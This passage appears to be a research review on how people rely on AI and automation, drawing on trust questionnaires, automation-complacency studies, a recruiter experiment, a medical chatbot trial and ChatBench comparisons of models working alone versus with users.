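### Asking people what they think

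None of these measures shows what people believe about a model. To measure user calibration, researchers can ask participants how many of the model's answers they think were right. If participants say 90 out of 100 for a model that got 80 right, they have overestimated it by 10 points. Bo and colleagues tested a related kind of calibration by asking participants how sure they were of their own answers before and after the advice. Well-calibrated people should gain less confidence after wrongly accepting or rejecting advice than after deciding correctly, but in some conditions participants gained more.

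Other questionnaires ask about trustworthiness in general. In *Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness*, Yankouskaya, Barajeeh and colleagues turned the dimensions of TrustLLM, one of the large benchmark collections, into a questionnaire called PT-LLM-8. Its eight statements all begin "I trust my primary LLM will", where LLM stands for large language model. They cover factual accuracy, data security, fairness, harmful content, performance across topics, clear explanations, use of feedback, and compliance with the law. The last replaced TrustLLM's "machine ethics", which the researchers thought users couldn't judge reliably. Users rate each statement from 0 to 10, for a total of up to 80.

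PT-LLM-8 makes it possible to compare a model's benchmark scores with its users' ratings on roughly the same dimensions. TrustLLM can show that a model is truthful but bad at protecting privacy. But among the 752 British users who tested PT-LLM-8, people who gave a high rating on one statement tended to give high ratings on all of them, and a single underlying factor accounted for about 64 percent of the variation. Ratings of factual accuracy and data security had a correlation of 0.66, even though users can check some facts but can seldom see what a company does with their data. Users may have applied one general impression of the model to every statement.

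The questionnaire's eight items give consistent results (a Cronbach's alpha of 0.90, where 1 is the maximum), but this doesn't show that people with high totals make good decisions. Yankouskaya and colleagues compared the totals with personality, self-rated skill and how helpful people found their model, but not with whether people accepted its correct answers and rejected its wrong ones. Users who both spoke and typed to their model gave it about 8 points more than those who only typed. Everyone in the sample used a model almost daily or depended on one, so the results exclude people who distrust these systems enough to avoid them.

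Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026) compared trust questionnaires with behaviour in *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*. They gave 385 people a description of a patient's symptoms and had them choose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and self-care. Participants then saw a language model's advice and chose again. Only the 146 whose first choice differed from the advice could switch to it. The correlation between trust and switching was 0.35 for a new questionnaire about that particular piece of advice, 0.24 for the most widely used questionnaire on trust in automation, and 0.07 for one on people's general readiness to trust technology. Squaring the highest correlation shows that even the best questionnaire accounted for only about 12 percent of the variation in switching. Participants filled in the questionnaires after their second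 choice, so those who had just switched may have reported more trust to be consistent with that choice.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a somewhat higher correlation, 0.425, between how much people said they relied on an AI and how often they followed its recommendations. Both studies measured whether people followed advice, right or wrong. A person who trusts the AI and follows more of its advice will accept more correct answers and more wrong ones, so these correlations can't show that trust leads to appropriate reliance.

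### Fewer accepted errors or better decisions

A better model can reduce the number of errors people accept without changing how they judge its answers. Suppose models A and B answer the same 100 questions, and A gets 20 wrong while B gets 5 wrong.

| Model and users | Wrong answers | Share of wrong answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, users accept 90% of everything | 20 | 90% | 18 |
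| B, users accept 90% of everything | 5 | 90% | 4.5 |
| A, careful users | 20 | 20% | 4 |
| B, trusting users | 5 | 99% | 4.95 |

If users accept 90 percent of everything, moving from A to B cuts accepted errors from 18 to 4.5. This could prevent much harm, but the over-reliance rate is still 90 percent and discrimination is still zero. If a worse model later replaces B, these users will accept 90 percent of the new model's errors too.

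A single rate of appropriate reliance can rise even when users' judgement doesn't improve. With model A, users accept 72 correct answers and reject 2 wrong ones, so 74 percent of their decisions are appropriate. With model B the figure is 86 percent, although users behave the same way. The rate can also rise when the model stays the same and people follow it more often. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to an AI's advice raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations did not measurably help participants tell correct advice from incorrect advice. Participants overrode 37.7 percent of the incorrect advice with explanations and 40 percent without them.

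The last two rows of the table show how users can accept more errors from the better model. Perhaps A's users see so many mistakes that they check everything, while B's users have stopped checking. A's users then accept 4 errors and B's users accept 4.95. B may still be the better choice, because if both groups accept every correct answer, B's users get 95 of them and A's users get 80. Which model does more good then depends on how harmful an accepted error is and on what A's users do after they reject an answer.

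This reversal requires very careful users. Because B makes only 5 errors, it can leave more accepted errors than A only if A's users accept fewer than a quarter of A's 20. Participants in the hotel-review experiment accepted 28 to 31 percent of wrong advice, counting only cases in which their initial answer was right. The reversal is much easier when the two models make similar numbers of errors. If A made 7 errors instead of 20, B could leave more accepted errors as long as A's users accepted fewer than 71 percent of A's errors.

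Fewer harmful outcomes and more appropriate reliance are different results, and researchers testing whether scores predict reliance have to specify in advance which one they mean. If most people accept most answers, a score that tracks accuracy will almost automatically predict the number of accepted errors. It may still fail to predict over-reliance rates or how well people discriminate between correct and incorrect answers.

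### What would count as prediction

To test whether trustworthiness scores predict appropriate reliance, researchers need to compare many models with different scores while keeping the people and tasks the same. If lawyers used model A to check contracts and schoolchildren used model B for homework, a difference in reliance could come from the users or the tasks rather than the models. Researchers can avoid this by randomly assigning people from the same pool to models and giving them the same questions. They also need to measure what people do, because the questionnaires discussed above are a poor substitute for behaviour.

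A study with thousands of participants but only three models has only three data points for relating scores to reliance. With 3 models, a correlation must exceed about 0.997 to be statistically significant at the 5 percent level. The threshold falls to about 0.63 with 10 models and about 0.36 with 30. If scores and reliance were unrelated, three models would still rank in the same order on both about one time in six by chance.

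Ten models is still a small sample. If the true correlation were 0.5, which would be useful to know about, a study of 10 models would fail to find a significant result roughly 70 percent of the time, compared with roughly 20 percent for 30 models. These figures assume that the models are independent. Several versions of one company's model may share much of their training and style, so they add less information than the same number of unrelated models.

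Choosing how often the AI should be wrong is also difficult. The program in the hotel-review experiment was 86 percent accurate, but Schemmer and colleagues chose the reviews so that it was right on only half of them. Bo and colleagues also showed good and bad advice equally often. This gives researchers enough errors to study, but doing the same with every model would remove the difference in accuracy that users might respond to. Keeping the real error rates means collecting many more answers. If B is wrong on 5 questions in 100 and people working alone get 60 percent of those right, only 3 questions in 100 can contribute to RSR.

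A useful score should also predict reliance better than simpler information, such as a model's exam results. The most direct test would be to estimate the relationship between scores and reliance for one set of models, then use it to predict how people will rely on other models.

Prediction across models is easy to confuse with prediction across questions. A study might find that people accept a model's answers more often on the questions it gets right, perhaps because those questions are easy and people can check the answers themselves. That would show some discrimination between right and wrong answers, but not that people discriminate better when they use a model with a higher trustworthiness score. Researchers may learn a lot about questions from ten thousand decisions about three models' answers, but they still have only three models to compare.

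Neither kind of prediction shows that accuracy causes people to rely on a model more appropriately. Models with higher scores may also write longer answers or sound more confident, and those features could be changing people's behaviour instead. To isolate the effect of accuracy, researchers could randomly assign people to versions of a chatbot that differ in how often they are wrong but are otherwise as similar as possible. A hospital choosing between existing models could use a score that predicts reliance without knowing why it does, but a developer who wants to improve reliance by raising the score needs the causal evidence. If longer answers explain the correlation, making the model more accurate may not change people's reliance.

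## Did people rely more appropriately on more reliable machines before chatbots?

Long before chatbots, researchers used simulated factories and cockpits to vary a machine's reliability while keeping everything else the same, by controlling when the automation failed. These experiments showed that people respond to reliability, but also that when failures become rare, people check less and can miss more of the failures that remain.

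### Trust after a fault

In 1992, Lee and Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant in which they could choose between manual and automatic control. Trust fell when the automation developed a fault. The effect was largest at first and faded gradually, but trust did not fully recover once the automation was working properly again. Lee and See suggest one reason is that operators who have switched to manual control can no longer see how well the automation would have done, so they get no evidence that it has improved.

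A fault in one automatic controller did not reduce the operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently. When choosing between manual and automatic control, the operators also compared their trust in the machine with their confidence in their own ability, and those who trusted themselves more tended to take over.

However, Lee and Moray (1992) found in *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process* that operators switched to manual control when faults made automatic control impossible. But when a disturbance affected manual control, very few switched to automatic control, even when keeping manual control led to a catastrophic failure.

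In the research that Lee and See reviewed, a small fault with unpredictable effects damaged trust more than a large but constant one, which operators could learn to work around. Early faults also made people trust and use a machine less, even after it had improved.

### How good an aid has to be

Wickens and Dixon (2007) combined 35 results from 20 studies of *diagnostic automation*, meaning alarms and other aids that indicate to an operator whether something is wrong. They estimated that people did worse with an aid than without it when its reliability was below about 70 percent.

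*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, from the same year, puts the threshold at around 75 percent. It also reports that people using an aid more reliable than themselves do better than they would alone, but not as well as if they had simply followed the aid. People depend on an aid less as it gets worse, but they may keep depending on it when it is so unreliable that they would do better to ignore it. Their reliance therefore moves in the right direction but not far enough, which Lee and See would call poor resolution.

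Under-reliance on good aids can be severe. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, participants chose between two possibilities with help from an aid that also gave a confidence estimate. The aid was about as sensitive as one that is right 93 percent of the time. Even so, people who used it did almost as badly as the least efficient method the researchers considered for combining two judgements. Pairs of people combined their judgements much more efficiently.

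### Telling people a score

In most of these experiments, people learned about reliability by using the machine. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, also gave participants a figure for the model's reliability, which makes their study the closest early test of publishing a trustworthiness score. They asked 1,994 people to predict the outcomes of 40 real speed dates. Participants read about both daters, including how one had rated the other on traits such as attractiveness and sincerity, and guessed whether the rater wanted a second date. They then saw a model's prediction and could change their own.

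Some participants had read that the model was 60, 70, 90 or 95 percent accurate on a large set of earlier dates, and others had read no figure. The figures were true, because the researchers had built four models with those accuracies. But they chose 40 dates on which all four models made the same predictions, so every participant got the same advice, which was right 80 percent of the time.

People who were told the model was 90 or 95 percent accurate switched to its prediction more often than people who were told 60 percent, 70 percent or nothing. Stated accuracy explained about 6 percent of the variation in how often people switched. Halfway through, participants saw how accurate they and the model had been so far. After that, stated accuracy still had a detectable effect, but it explained only 1.4 percent of the variation. Paying some participants ten cents for each correct prediction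 made no detectable difference.

Two further experiments varied the accuracy that people observed. In the first, with 757 new participants, the model was right on either all or 55 percent of the first 20 dates. When it was right on all of them, people who had been told it was 90 percent accurate still followed it more than people who had been told 60 percent. When it was right on 55 percent, the stated figures no longer made a detectable difference. The last experiment, with 1,042 people, used stated accuracies of 50 and 90 percent and varied how well the model did on the first 20 dates. Everyone then got the same predictions for the next 20. People followed the model more if it had done well earlier, whichever figure they had read, but the stated figure also mattered.

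A score can therefore change behaviour, at least when it appears beside every prediction, as it did here. But Yin and colleagues measured how often people followed the model, whether or not its prediction was correct, which doesn't show whether the score made reliance more appropriate. Seeing a figure of 95 percent led people to follow the advice more than others did, although the advice was no better.

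The "observed" accuracy was also a kind of score. Participants never found out whether any single prediction was right. At the halfway point, they saw only two percentages, the model's accuracy and their own on the cases they had just worked on. An exploratory analysis suggested that people generally trusted the model more afterwards if it had been more accurate than they were, unless it had fallen well short of its stated accuracy. Chatbot users seldom see this kind of comparison.

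*Misplaced Trust* (2020) noted that there was still no conclusive evidence on whether performance figures improve people's use of a model's recommendations, or on which people they help. Some evidence from aviation is encouraging. In one study that Lee and See describe, pilots who knew that a tool for predicting aircraft paths was not completely reliable divided their attention better between its predictions and the raw data.

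### When failures become rare

Muir and Moray found in 1996 that operators used automation they trusted and rejected automation they distrusted. The more operators trusted the automation, the less they monitored it. *Complacency* is the usual name for monitoring a machine too little because it normally works.

Workload makes a large difference to how well people monitor automation. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh in which people who monitored highly reliable automation while doing other tasks were poor at detecting its failures. In an earlier study, people who only had to monitor the automation detected almost all of its failures. Researchers repeated the experiment with experienced pilots and with rarer, more realistic failures, and got the same results. In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency affects experts as well as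 novices and that simple practice does not cure it.

People also miss rare things when no automation is involved. In an experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), volunteers searched cluttered pictures for tools, much as airport staff search X-rays of luggage. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30 percent when only 1 picture in 100 did.

This could also happen with an AI system. Suppose it takes a minute to check an answer. If 1 answer in 5 is wrong, someone who checks everything will find a mistake every five minutes on average. If 1 in 200 is wrong, she will work for more than three hours between mistakes, and nearly every check will seem like a waste of time. She may start to skip checks or do them carelessly. The errors she then accepts usually look like correct answers, so she has no reason to become more careful.

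By then she may also be less able to deal with an error. Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that automation often leaves the operator to monitor the system and take over when it goes wrong. Taking over requires manual skill, and finding the fault requires understanding the process, but an operator who mostly watches gets little practice at either. *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) uses the line "The higher the tree, the harder it falls" to describe automation, which helps while it is correct but hurts when it fails.

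Practice may help if people do the job by hand. In one flight simulation that Lee and See describe, participants took over engine monitoring from the automation for ten minutes. Afterward, they were substantially better at detecting its failures than people who had relied on it throughout.

### The recruiter experiment

If people check less as a machine improves, a better machine could in principle lead to worse decisions. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell’Acqua made this argument with a mathematical model and then tested it on professional recruiters.

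In the model, a recruiter must decide whether a candidate is good. An AI gives her the probability that the candidate is good, and she can either act on it or investigate, which takes effort but always reveals the right answer. She investigates only if the AI's prediction is uncertain enough. Suppose she gains 1 point for a correct decision and loses 0.1 points for investigating. If an AI is always 80 percent confident and is correct 80 percent of the time, she investigates every candidate and makes no mistakes. If a better AI is always 92 percent confident and is correct 92 percent of the time, investigating is no longer worth the effort, so she follows the AI and gets 8 percent of her decisions wrong.

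Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters at their usual hourly rates, with a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each had to decide which of 44 applicants to interview for a job that required mathematical ability. The applications used data from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so each had a right answer. Dell'Acqua randomly assigned each recruiter no AI, an AI that was right about 75 percent of the time, one that was right about 85 percent of the time, or one that was always right. Those with an AI knew roughly how accurate it was and could practise with it on eight applications, with feedback. The main results come from the next 32 applications, on which recruiters got no feedback. The estimates below adjust for differences between the recruiters.

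| AI's accuracy alone | Recruiters' accuracy | AI recommendations followed | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72.3% | – | 20 |
| 75% | 75.4% | 53% | 30 |
| 85% | 74.4% | 74% | 19 |
| 100% | 84.8% | 85% | 19 |

Recruiters with the 75 percent AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85 percent AI, which is strong evidence that they tried harder. However, they did not click on significantly more of the applicants' information. The evidence that they made better decisions is much weaker. If the two AIs had led to equally accurate decisions, a gap of one point or more would still have arisen by chance about half the time. Dell'Acqua also used a score from 1 to 10 that gave recruiters more credit for being confident when they were right. Recruiters with the 75 percent AI scored about 0.2 points higher on this measure, a difference of borderline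 statistical significance.

Recruiters with the 85 percent AI were slightly more accurate than those with no AI, though that difference was not significant either. Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, quoted by Collins (2024) in *Human-AI collaboration*, however, says that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none.

Collins also points out that the recruiters with the 85 percent AI would have done far better by following it every time. Judging from the averages in the table, out of 100 applications they accepted about 7 of the AI's 15 wrong recommendations and rejected about 18 of its 85 correct ones, so under-reliance caused more of their mistakes than "falling asleep" did. Recruiters with the 75 percent AI accepted only about 1 of its 25 wrong recommendations and rejected about 23 of its 75 correct ones. By that reckoning, they were much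 better at telling wrong recommendations from correct ones, although they made almost the same total number of mistakes. But catching 24 errors out of 25 seems too good for people who got 28 percent of applications wrong without help, so these estimates need checking against the individual decisions.

The model assumes that effort always reveals the right answer, but the recruiters who worked hardest were right only about three-quarters of the time. Dell'Acqua acknowledges this simplification and argues that the same tension would exist without it. Still, the less people can achieve by checking, the less accuracy is lost when a better AI discourages them from doing so.

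Another problem is that the two AIs came with different descriptions. Recruiters read that the better one had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the other had performed "well" and made "some". Collins suspects that the words mattered more than the percentages, if anything did. The speed-dating experiment gives this some support. Once its participants had seen how the model performed, there was no longer a detectable difference in behavior between those who had read 70 percent and those who had read 90 percent, and the recruiters' figures were less than 20 points apart. A new experiment could test this by swapping the descriptions.

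Recruiters who said they had considerable experience gained less from the perfect AI than the others did (10.9 points versus 16.8), apparently because they overruled it more. They gained more from the 75 percent AI (3.1 points versus 0.4). A tendency to overrule the machine is useful only when the machine is wrong fairly often and the person knows enough to notice.

### Is it a mistake to check less?

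Checking a more reliable machine less often can be reasonable. Suppose the woman with the blood-pressure tablets could check an answer by ringing her pharmacist, which would take £3 worth of her time. If a wrong answer about ibuprofen would do £1,000 worth of harm on average, she should ring whenever the chance of an error is above 0.3 percent. If a wrong answer about a recipe would spoil a £10 dinner, checking it at the same cost is worthwhile only when the chance of an error is above 30 percent. She should therefore check both answers from chatbot A, which is wrong 40 percent of the time, but only the medicine answer from chatbot B, which is wrong 15 percent of the time.

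Lee and See mention a similar argument by Moray, who called a pattern of monitoring *eutactic* if it best balances the effort it takes against the probability of failures. An operator who monitors this way will miss some failures, so missing one does not by itself show that she is complacent.

But the argument depends on people knowing roughly how often the machine is wrong and how much harm an error would do. It is also weaker when the errors harm someone else. In the example of Dell'Acqua's model, the better AI raises the recruiter's payoff from 0.9 (a correct decision minus the effort) to 0.92 (a 92 percent chance of a correct decision with no effort). But her employer, who doesn't make the effort, now gets 8 wrong decisions in every 100 instead of none. An employer who wants those errors caught has to make checking easier or reward it more.

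The argument also doesn't cover people who check but miss the error. The volunteers who searched for tools had no other task, and they still missed a larger share of them when tools were rare. If a company tells its staff to review every answer from a very accurate chatbot, they may catch far fewer errors than the company expects.

### What is different about chatbots

The older machines mostly did one job. Participants in the speed-dating experiment chose between two answers, and the recruiters decided whether or not to interview. In such tasks, a reliability percentage describes performance on similar cases. A chatbot may write a letter, explain a diagnosis and plan a holiday within an hour, and an answer can be mostly right but contain one dangerous sentence. It is much less clear what 85 percent reliability would mean across these tasks, or what the user should check.

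A chatbot's ability also varies between topics in ways that users can't easily see. Lee and Moray's operators could confine their distrust to the faulty controller because the plant had separate controllers. A chatbot answers in the same window and the same tone whether the question is about grammar, where it may be excellent, or an unusual drug interaction, where it may not be. A user who has already checked 50 of its answers about grammar may not check its answer about her medication.

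Finally, a chatbot's answer usually includes reasons to believe it. The speed-dating model gave only a prediction, so participants had to judge it against what they knew about the couple. Operators of older plants often had evidence from outside the automation. Lee and See quote one who used to judge a boiler by its sound and the colour of the fire, and who felt uneasy when computers separated him from those sights and sounds. The woman with the tablets may see only the chatbot's answer. If it is wrong, the accompanying explanation may make the error more convincing. Lee and See warned in 2004 that a computer designed as a conversational partner could lead people to attribute human traits to it and expect too much of it.

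## When a model scores higher alone, do people using it do better?

The recruiters and the speed-dating participants saw the AI's recommendation automatically. A chatbot user has to describe the problem first, and the answer depends on what she types. A model can therefore do well on a test that supplies the full question but badly with a user who leaves something out.

Researchers study this question by comparing two figures. *AI-alone accuracy* is how often the model answers correctly when given the full question with no person involved. *User-AI accuracy* is how often a person using the model ends up with the right answer. The studies below tested knowledge and reasoning, not truthfulness or safety. But TruthfulQA scores largely track general capability, so the results probably apply to truthfulness scores too.

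### A medical trial

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots help ordinary people decide what to do about symptoms. They asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine being the patient in one or two of ten medical scenarios. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the best course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. Naming at least one listed condition counted as correct.

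The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers) or to a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's. The researchers also gave the scenarios and questions directly to the models.

The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases on average, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5 percent. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of people using the models. If the rate for people using the models had been exactly 34.5 percent, the control group's rate would have been about 48 percent.

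The models were less accurate at choosing a course of action, getting 56.3 percent of cases right on average when working alone. Participants using them were right in fewer than 44.2 percent of cases and did not differ significantly from the control group. GPT-4o alone was right in 64.7 percent of cases and Llama 3 in 48.8 percent, but neither model's users did significantly better than people without a model. GPT-4o's users were still more willing than the control group to recommend language models to friends and family for medical purposes.

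Part of the 60-point gap in naming conditions may come from the scoring. It didn't penalize wrong guesses, so a longer list was more likely to include a relevant condition, but participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average. Someone who had read about three conditions may have listed only the one that decided her choice. But this doesn't explain why people with a chatbot did worse than the control group, which answered the same questions and was scored the same way.

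### Where the right answers went

Out of 100 typical cases, the models named a relevant condition in about 95 when they had the full scenario, and in about 69 when they were talking with participants. The participants then named a relevant condition in at most 34 or 35 cases. The models therefore mentioned a relevant condition in about 26 fewer cases during conversation, and participants named one in about 34 fewer cases than the models had.

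The earlier loss often began with users leaving out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 randomly chosen conversations and found that the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information in 16. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later. One participant, whose scenario described gallstones, never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

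Small omissions could greatly change the advice. Two participants described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light to GPT-4o. It advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care, which was correct because the scenario described bleeding around the brain. Only the second participant had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, a detail a doctor would probably have asked about.

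The models also made mistakes of their own. In two of the sampled conversations, the model started with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones after the user gave more details. In another, it recommended calling both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number.

The later loss occurred when people chose among the suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, and 34.0 percent of these were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7 percent were correct. Picking at random from the model's suggestions would have given about 34 percent, so they were very poor at telling correct suggestions from incorrect ones. One participant explained a decision by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident". But another held back a symptom to test the model's suggestions against it, and some steered the model away from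 a mistake.

The three models ranked differently at each stage, and their own results did not show which one's users would do best. Llama 3 was the best at naming conditions without a user, Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition most often in conversation, and GPT-4o's users named the largest number of relevant conditions on average. Some of these differences were small enough to be chance, and three models are too few to show a pattern.

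### Exam questions and simulated patients

Developers often support medical claims with results on MedQA, a benchmark of questions from medical licensing exams. Bean and colleagues took the 236 MedQA questions that mentioned conditions relevant to their ten scenarios and compared each of three models' scores with its users' results. The exam score was higher than users' accuracy at naming conditions in all 30 comparisons, and higher than their accuracy at choosing a course of action in 26. In several cases a model scored above 80 percent on the exam questions while its users scored below 20 percent on the matching scenario. The two sets of results were largely uncorrelated, though a comparison of only three models can't show whether models with better exam results have more successful users.

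The researchers also had GPT-4o play the patient in place of the participants in 300 conversations, with instructions to use everyday language and ask the other model for help. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7 percent of cases and chose the right course of action in 57.3 percent, well above the real participants' rates. They were also much more uniform than real people, since in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did. Their results were only weakly related to real people's choices of action and unrelated to how often real people named a relevant condition.

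### The same questions with and without a user

The comparison with MedQA changes the task as well as adding a person, because a medical scenario is very different from an exam question. Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025), in *ChatBench*, kept the questions the same. They took 396 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral judgement from MMLU, a well-known benchmark of knowledge and reasoning. They recruited 650 people to answer some of the questions alone and others with an unnamed chatbot, which was either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Participants earned ten cents for each correct answer. They could ask the chatbot whatever they liked but couldn't copy and paste the question.

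GPT-4o outscored Llama by an average of 25 percentage points when the models worked alone. With users, the lead shrank to 9 points if people could consult the chatbot straight away, and to 5 points if they had to answer by themselves first.

Averaged across the five subjects, GPT-4o was 85 percent accurate alone and its users about 75 percent, while Llama was 61 percent accurate alone and its users between 67 and 70 percent. The gap was smaller between users than between models partly because Llama's users could correct some of its mistakes, especially on the moral questions, where people working alone scored 79 percent and Llama only 49. The smaller gap therefore doesn't have to mean that users wasted the better model's abilities.

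Chang and colleagues also checked whether people did well on the same questions as the model. The correlation between a question's AI-alone accuracy and its user-AI accuracy was about 0.45. If users had simply reproduced the model's performance, the correlation would have been between 0.88 and 0.94, rather than 1, because each question had only a few users. AI-alone accuracy was even worse at predicting how much the chatbot improved people's accuracy on a question, with a correlation of about 0.27. These correlations are across questions, so they don't show how well scores would predict results across many models.

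### How the test format changes the result

Many leaderboards test models on multiple-choice questions by requiring a single-letter reply, which is easy to mark. Chang and colleagues also tried a free-text format, in which the model received the question and options and replied in its own words, and a second model then extracted its answer. The table compares the model's scores in both formats with the scores of people who could use the chatbot straight away, all as percentages of correct answers.

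| Model and subject | People alone | Model alone, letter only | Model alone, free text | People with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, elementary maths | 78 | 74 | 99 | 92 |
| GPT-4o, high school maths | 41 | 49 | 85 | 70 |
| GPT-4o, college maths | 28 | 44 | 73 | 52 |
| GPT-4o, physics | 55 | 96 | 97 | 84 |
| GPT-4o, moral judgement | 73 | 80 | 72 | 79 |
| Llama, elementary maths | 81 | 43 | 88 | 86 |
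| Llama, high school maths | 45 | 30 | 64 | 62 |
| Llama, college maths | 40 | 30 | 41 | 46 |
| Llama, physics | 46 | 57 | 62 | 67 |
| Llama, moral judgement | 79 | 31 | 49 | 72 |

On high school mathematics, GPT-4o alone scores 49 percent in the letter-only format and 85 percent in free text. People using the same model on the same questions score 70 percent, so they seem to improve on the model if the comparison is with its letter-only score and to make it worse if the comparison is with its free-text score. The letter-only score is probably so low because the model can't work through the problem before it answers. A chatbot can, so free text is the fairer comparison. On average, letter-only accuracy differed from user-AI accuracy by 21 percentage points, and free-text accuracy differed by 10.

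Even the free-text format gives the model the complete question and all the options, while users often gave it less. In one question, a number rounded to the nearest hundred is 500, and participants must choose which of 458, 463, 547 and 559 it could not have been. A participant who asks the model only how to round to the nearest hundred may get a good explanation and still choose the wrong answer.

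Chang and colleagues estimated that only 34 percent of conversations resembled the benchmark, meaning the user began with a near-exact version of the question, the model answered, and the user submitted that answer.

They also trained GPT-4o to imitate their participants, using the conversations about 237 of the questions, and tested this simulated user on the other 159. Before training, it made too few of the mistakes people make, and its accuracy on each question correlated at about 0.4 with real users' accuracy. Training raised the correlation to 0.63 for conversations with GPT-4o and 0.65 for those with Llama. For Llama, however, the free-text test reached 0.61 on the same questions without a simulated user.

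### Poor information or poor reliance?

User-AI accuracy mixes two different problems. The model may never give the right answer because the user and the model exchange information badly, or it may give the right answer and the user may not accept it. If *g* is the share of conversations in which the model gives the right answer, *k* is the share of those in which the user ends with it, and *r* is the share of the other conversations in which the user gets the right answer anyway, then:

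user-AI accuracy = *g* × *k* + (1 − *g*) × *r*

Suppose that *r* is zero. If users leave out so many details that the model gives the right answer in only half of conversations, but always accept the right answer when they get it, user-AI accuracy is 50 percent. If the model always gives the right answer but users accept it only half the time, user-AI accuracy is also 50 percent. A chatbot that asked better questions would raise accuracy in the first case but not in the second.

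In the medical trial, *g* was about 69 percent and *k* was at most 50 percent, since some participants may have named a relevant condition without the model's help. If the models had mentioned a relevant condition as often as they did alone, and participants had still kept only half, about 47 percent of participants would have named one, which is close to the control group's rate. If participants had kept every relevant condition the models mentioned, 69 percent would have named one. Improving *k* therefore looks more valuable than improving *g* in this trial, although a better-informed model might also have been more convincing.

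In ChatBench, by contrast, Chang and colleagues examined more than 300 conversations in which the user answered incorrectly even though GPT-4o reliably answered the same question correctly alone. GPT-4o had given the user the correct answer in only 36 percent of these conversations, no clear answer in 43 percent, and a wrong answer in 21 percent. Under-reliance could explain the errors in the 36 percent, but poor exchange of information is the more likely cause of most of the others.

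The two studies may disagree because they counted different things. A multiple-choice question has one right answer, and a user who gets that answer from the model has little left to decide. In the medical trial, a model could mention the relevant condition in passing alongside one or two others, and the user had to work out which to take seriously. So *k* might be low there partly because the model presented its suggestions badly.

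The difference matters for the woman with the blood-pressure tablets. If she doesn't mention her kidney disease, a chatbot may correctly answer the question she typed but give advice that is wrong for her. Her mistake would lower user-AI accuracy, but getting the chatbot to ask about her kidneys would make more sense than teaching her to be more suspicious of chatbots.

### Conversation and static advice

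In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) argue that conversation can produce right answers that neither the person nor the model would have reached alone. They reanalysed the ChatBench data from 667 people, using a statistical model that separately estimates question difficulty, each person's ability alone, and their ability with a chatbot. They estimate that GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points and Llama raised it by 16, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. The two abilities correlated at only 0.34, so people who did well alone did not always do well with AI.

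People who did well with AI tended to write messages that took account of what information the model had and what else it needed, for example by explaining their own level or questioning a step. Riedl and Weidmann used a language model to score messages for these signs. People with higher scores got better responses from the chatbot but were not reliably better at answering alone, which fits the idea that much of the difference between users comes from how they exchange information. But a clear, specific message would get a better response whatever the user was thinking, so the result doesn't show that thinking about what information the model had caused the better responses.

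They then applied a similar method to the earlier experiments by Bansal and colleagues, in which 1,621 people saw an AI's recommendation and an explanation but couldn't talk to it. Nearly all of the gains came from following the AI when it was right. People got only 21 to 38 percent of the improvement they could have had by always choosing correctly between their own answer and the AI's. On every question the AI got wrong, people who saw its advice did worse than people working alone, but in ChatBench, people improved even on questions that the model couldn't solve alone.

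This contrast is probably weaker than it looks. In the static experiments, "the AI was wrong" means people saw a wrong recommendation, whereas in ChatBench it means the model got the question wrong when tested without a user. Chang and colleagues found that when users succeeded on questions the model nearly always failed alone, the model had given them the correct answer in almost half of the conversations. Something in the way people asked may have helped the model. That would be a benefit of conversation, but it wouldn't show that people who talk to a chatbot are better at resisting its wrong answers.

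The test format matters here as well. Riedl and Weidmann give AI-alone accuracy as 71 percent for GPT-4o and 39 percent for Llama, and report that people using GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone. ChatBench's letter-only results, averaged over all 396 questions, match those figures, while its free-text results average 87 and 64 percent. GPT-4o's users averaged about 78 percent, which is above the model's letter-only score but below its free-text score, and they were using the model in free text. Some of the questions that "the AI could not solve" may be ones it failed only when limited to a single letter.

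Riedl and Weidmann also estimated that using GPT-4o would turn a right answer into a wrong one on 8.6 percent of questions, and that in most of these cases (5.6 percent of questions) its advice would have been correct. Llama would do so on 12.3 percent of questions, mostly because it gave more wrong advice. Llama's users were no better than GPT-4o's at resisting each wrong answer, which is some evidence against the worry that a better model makes people more gullible. However, the error rates behind these estimates, 31 and 58 percent, are close to the letter-only rates and probably too high for a real conversation, so the exact split is doubtful.

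### Does the stronger model still help more?

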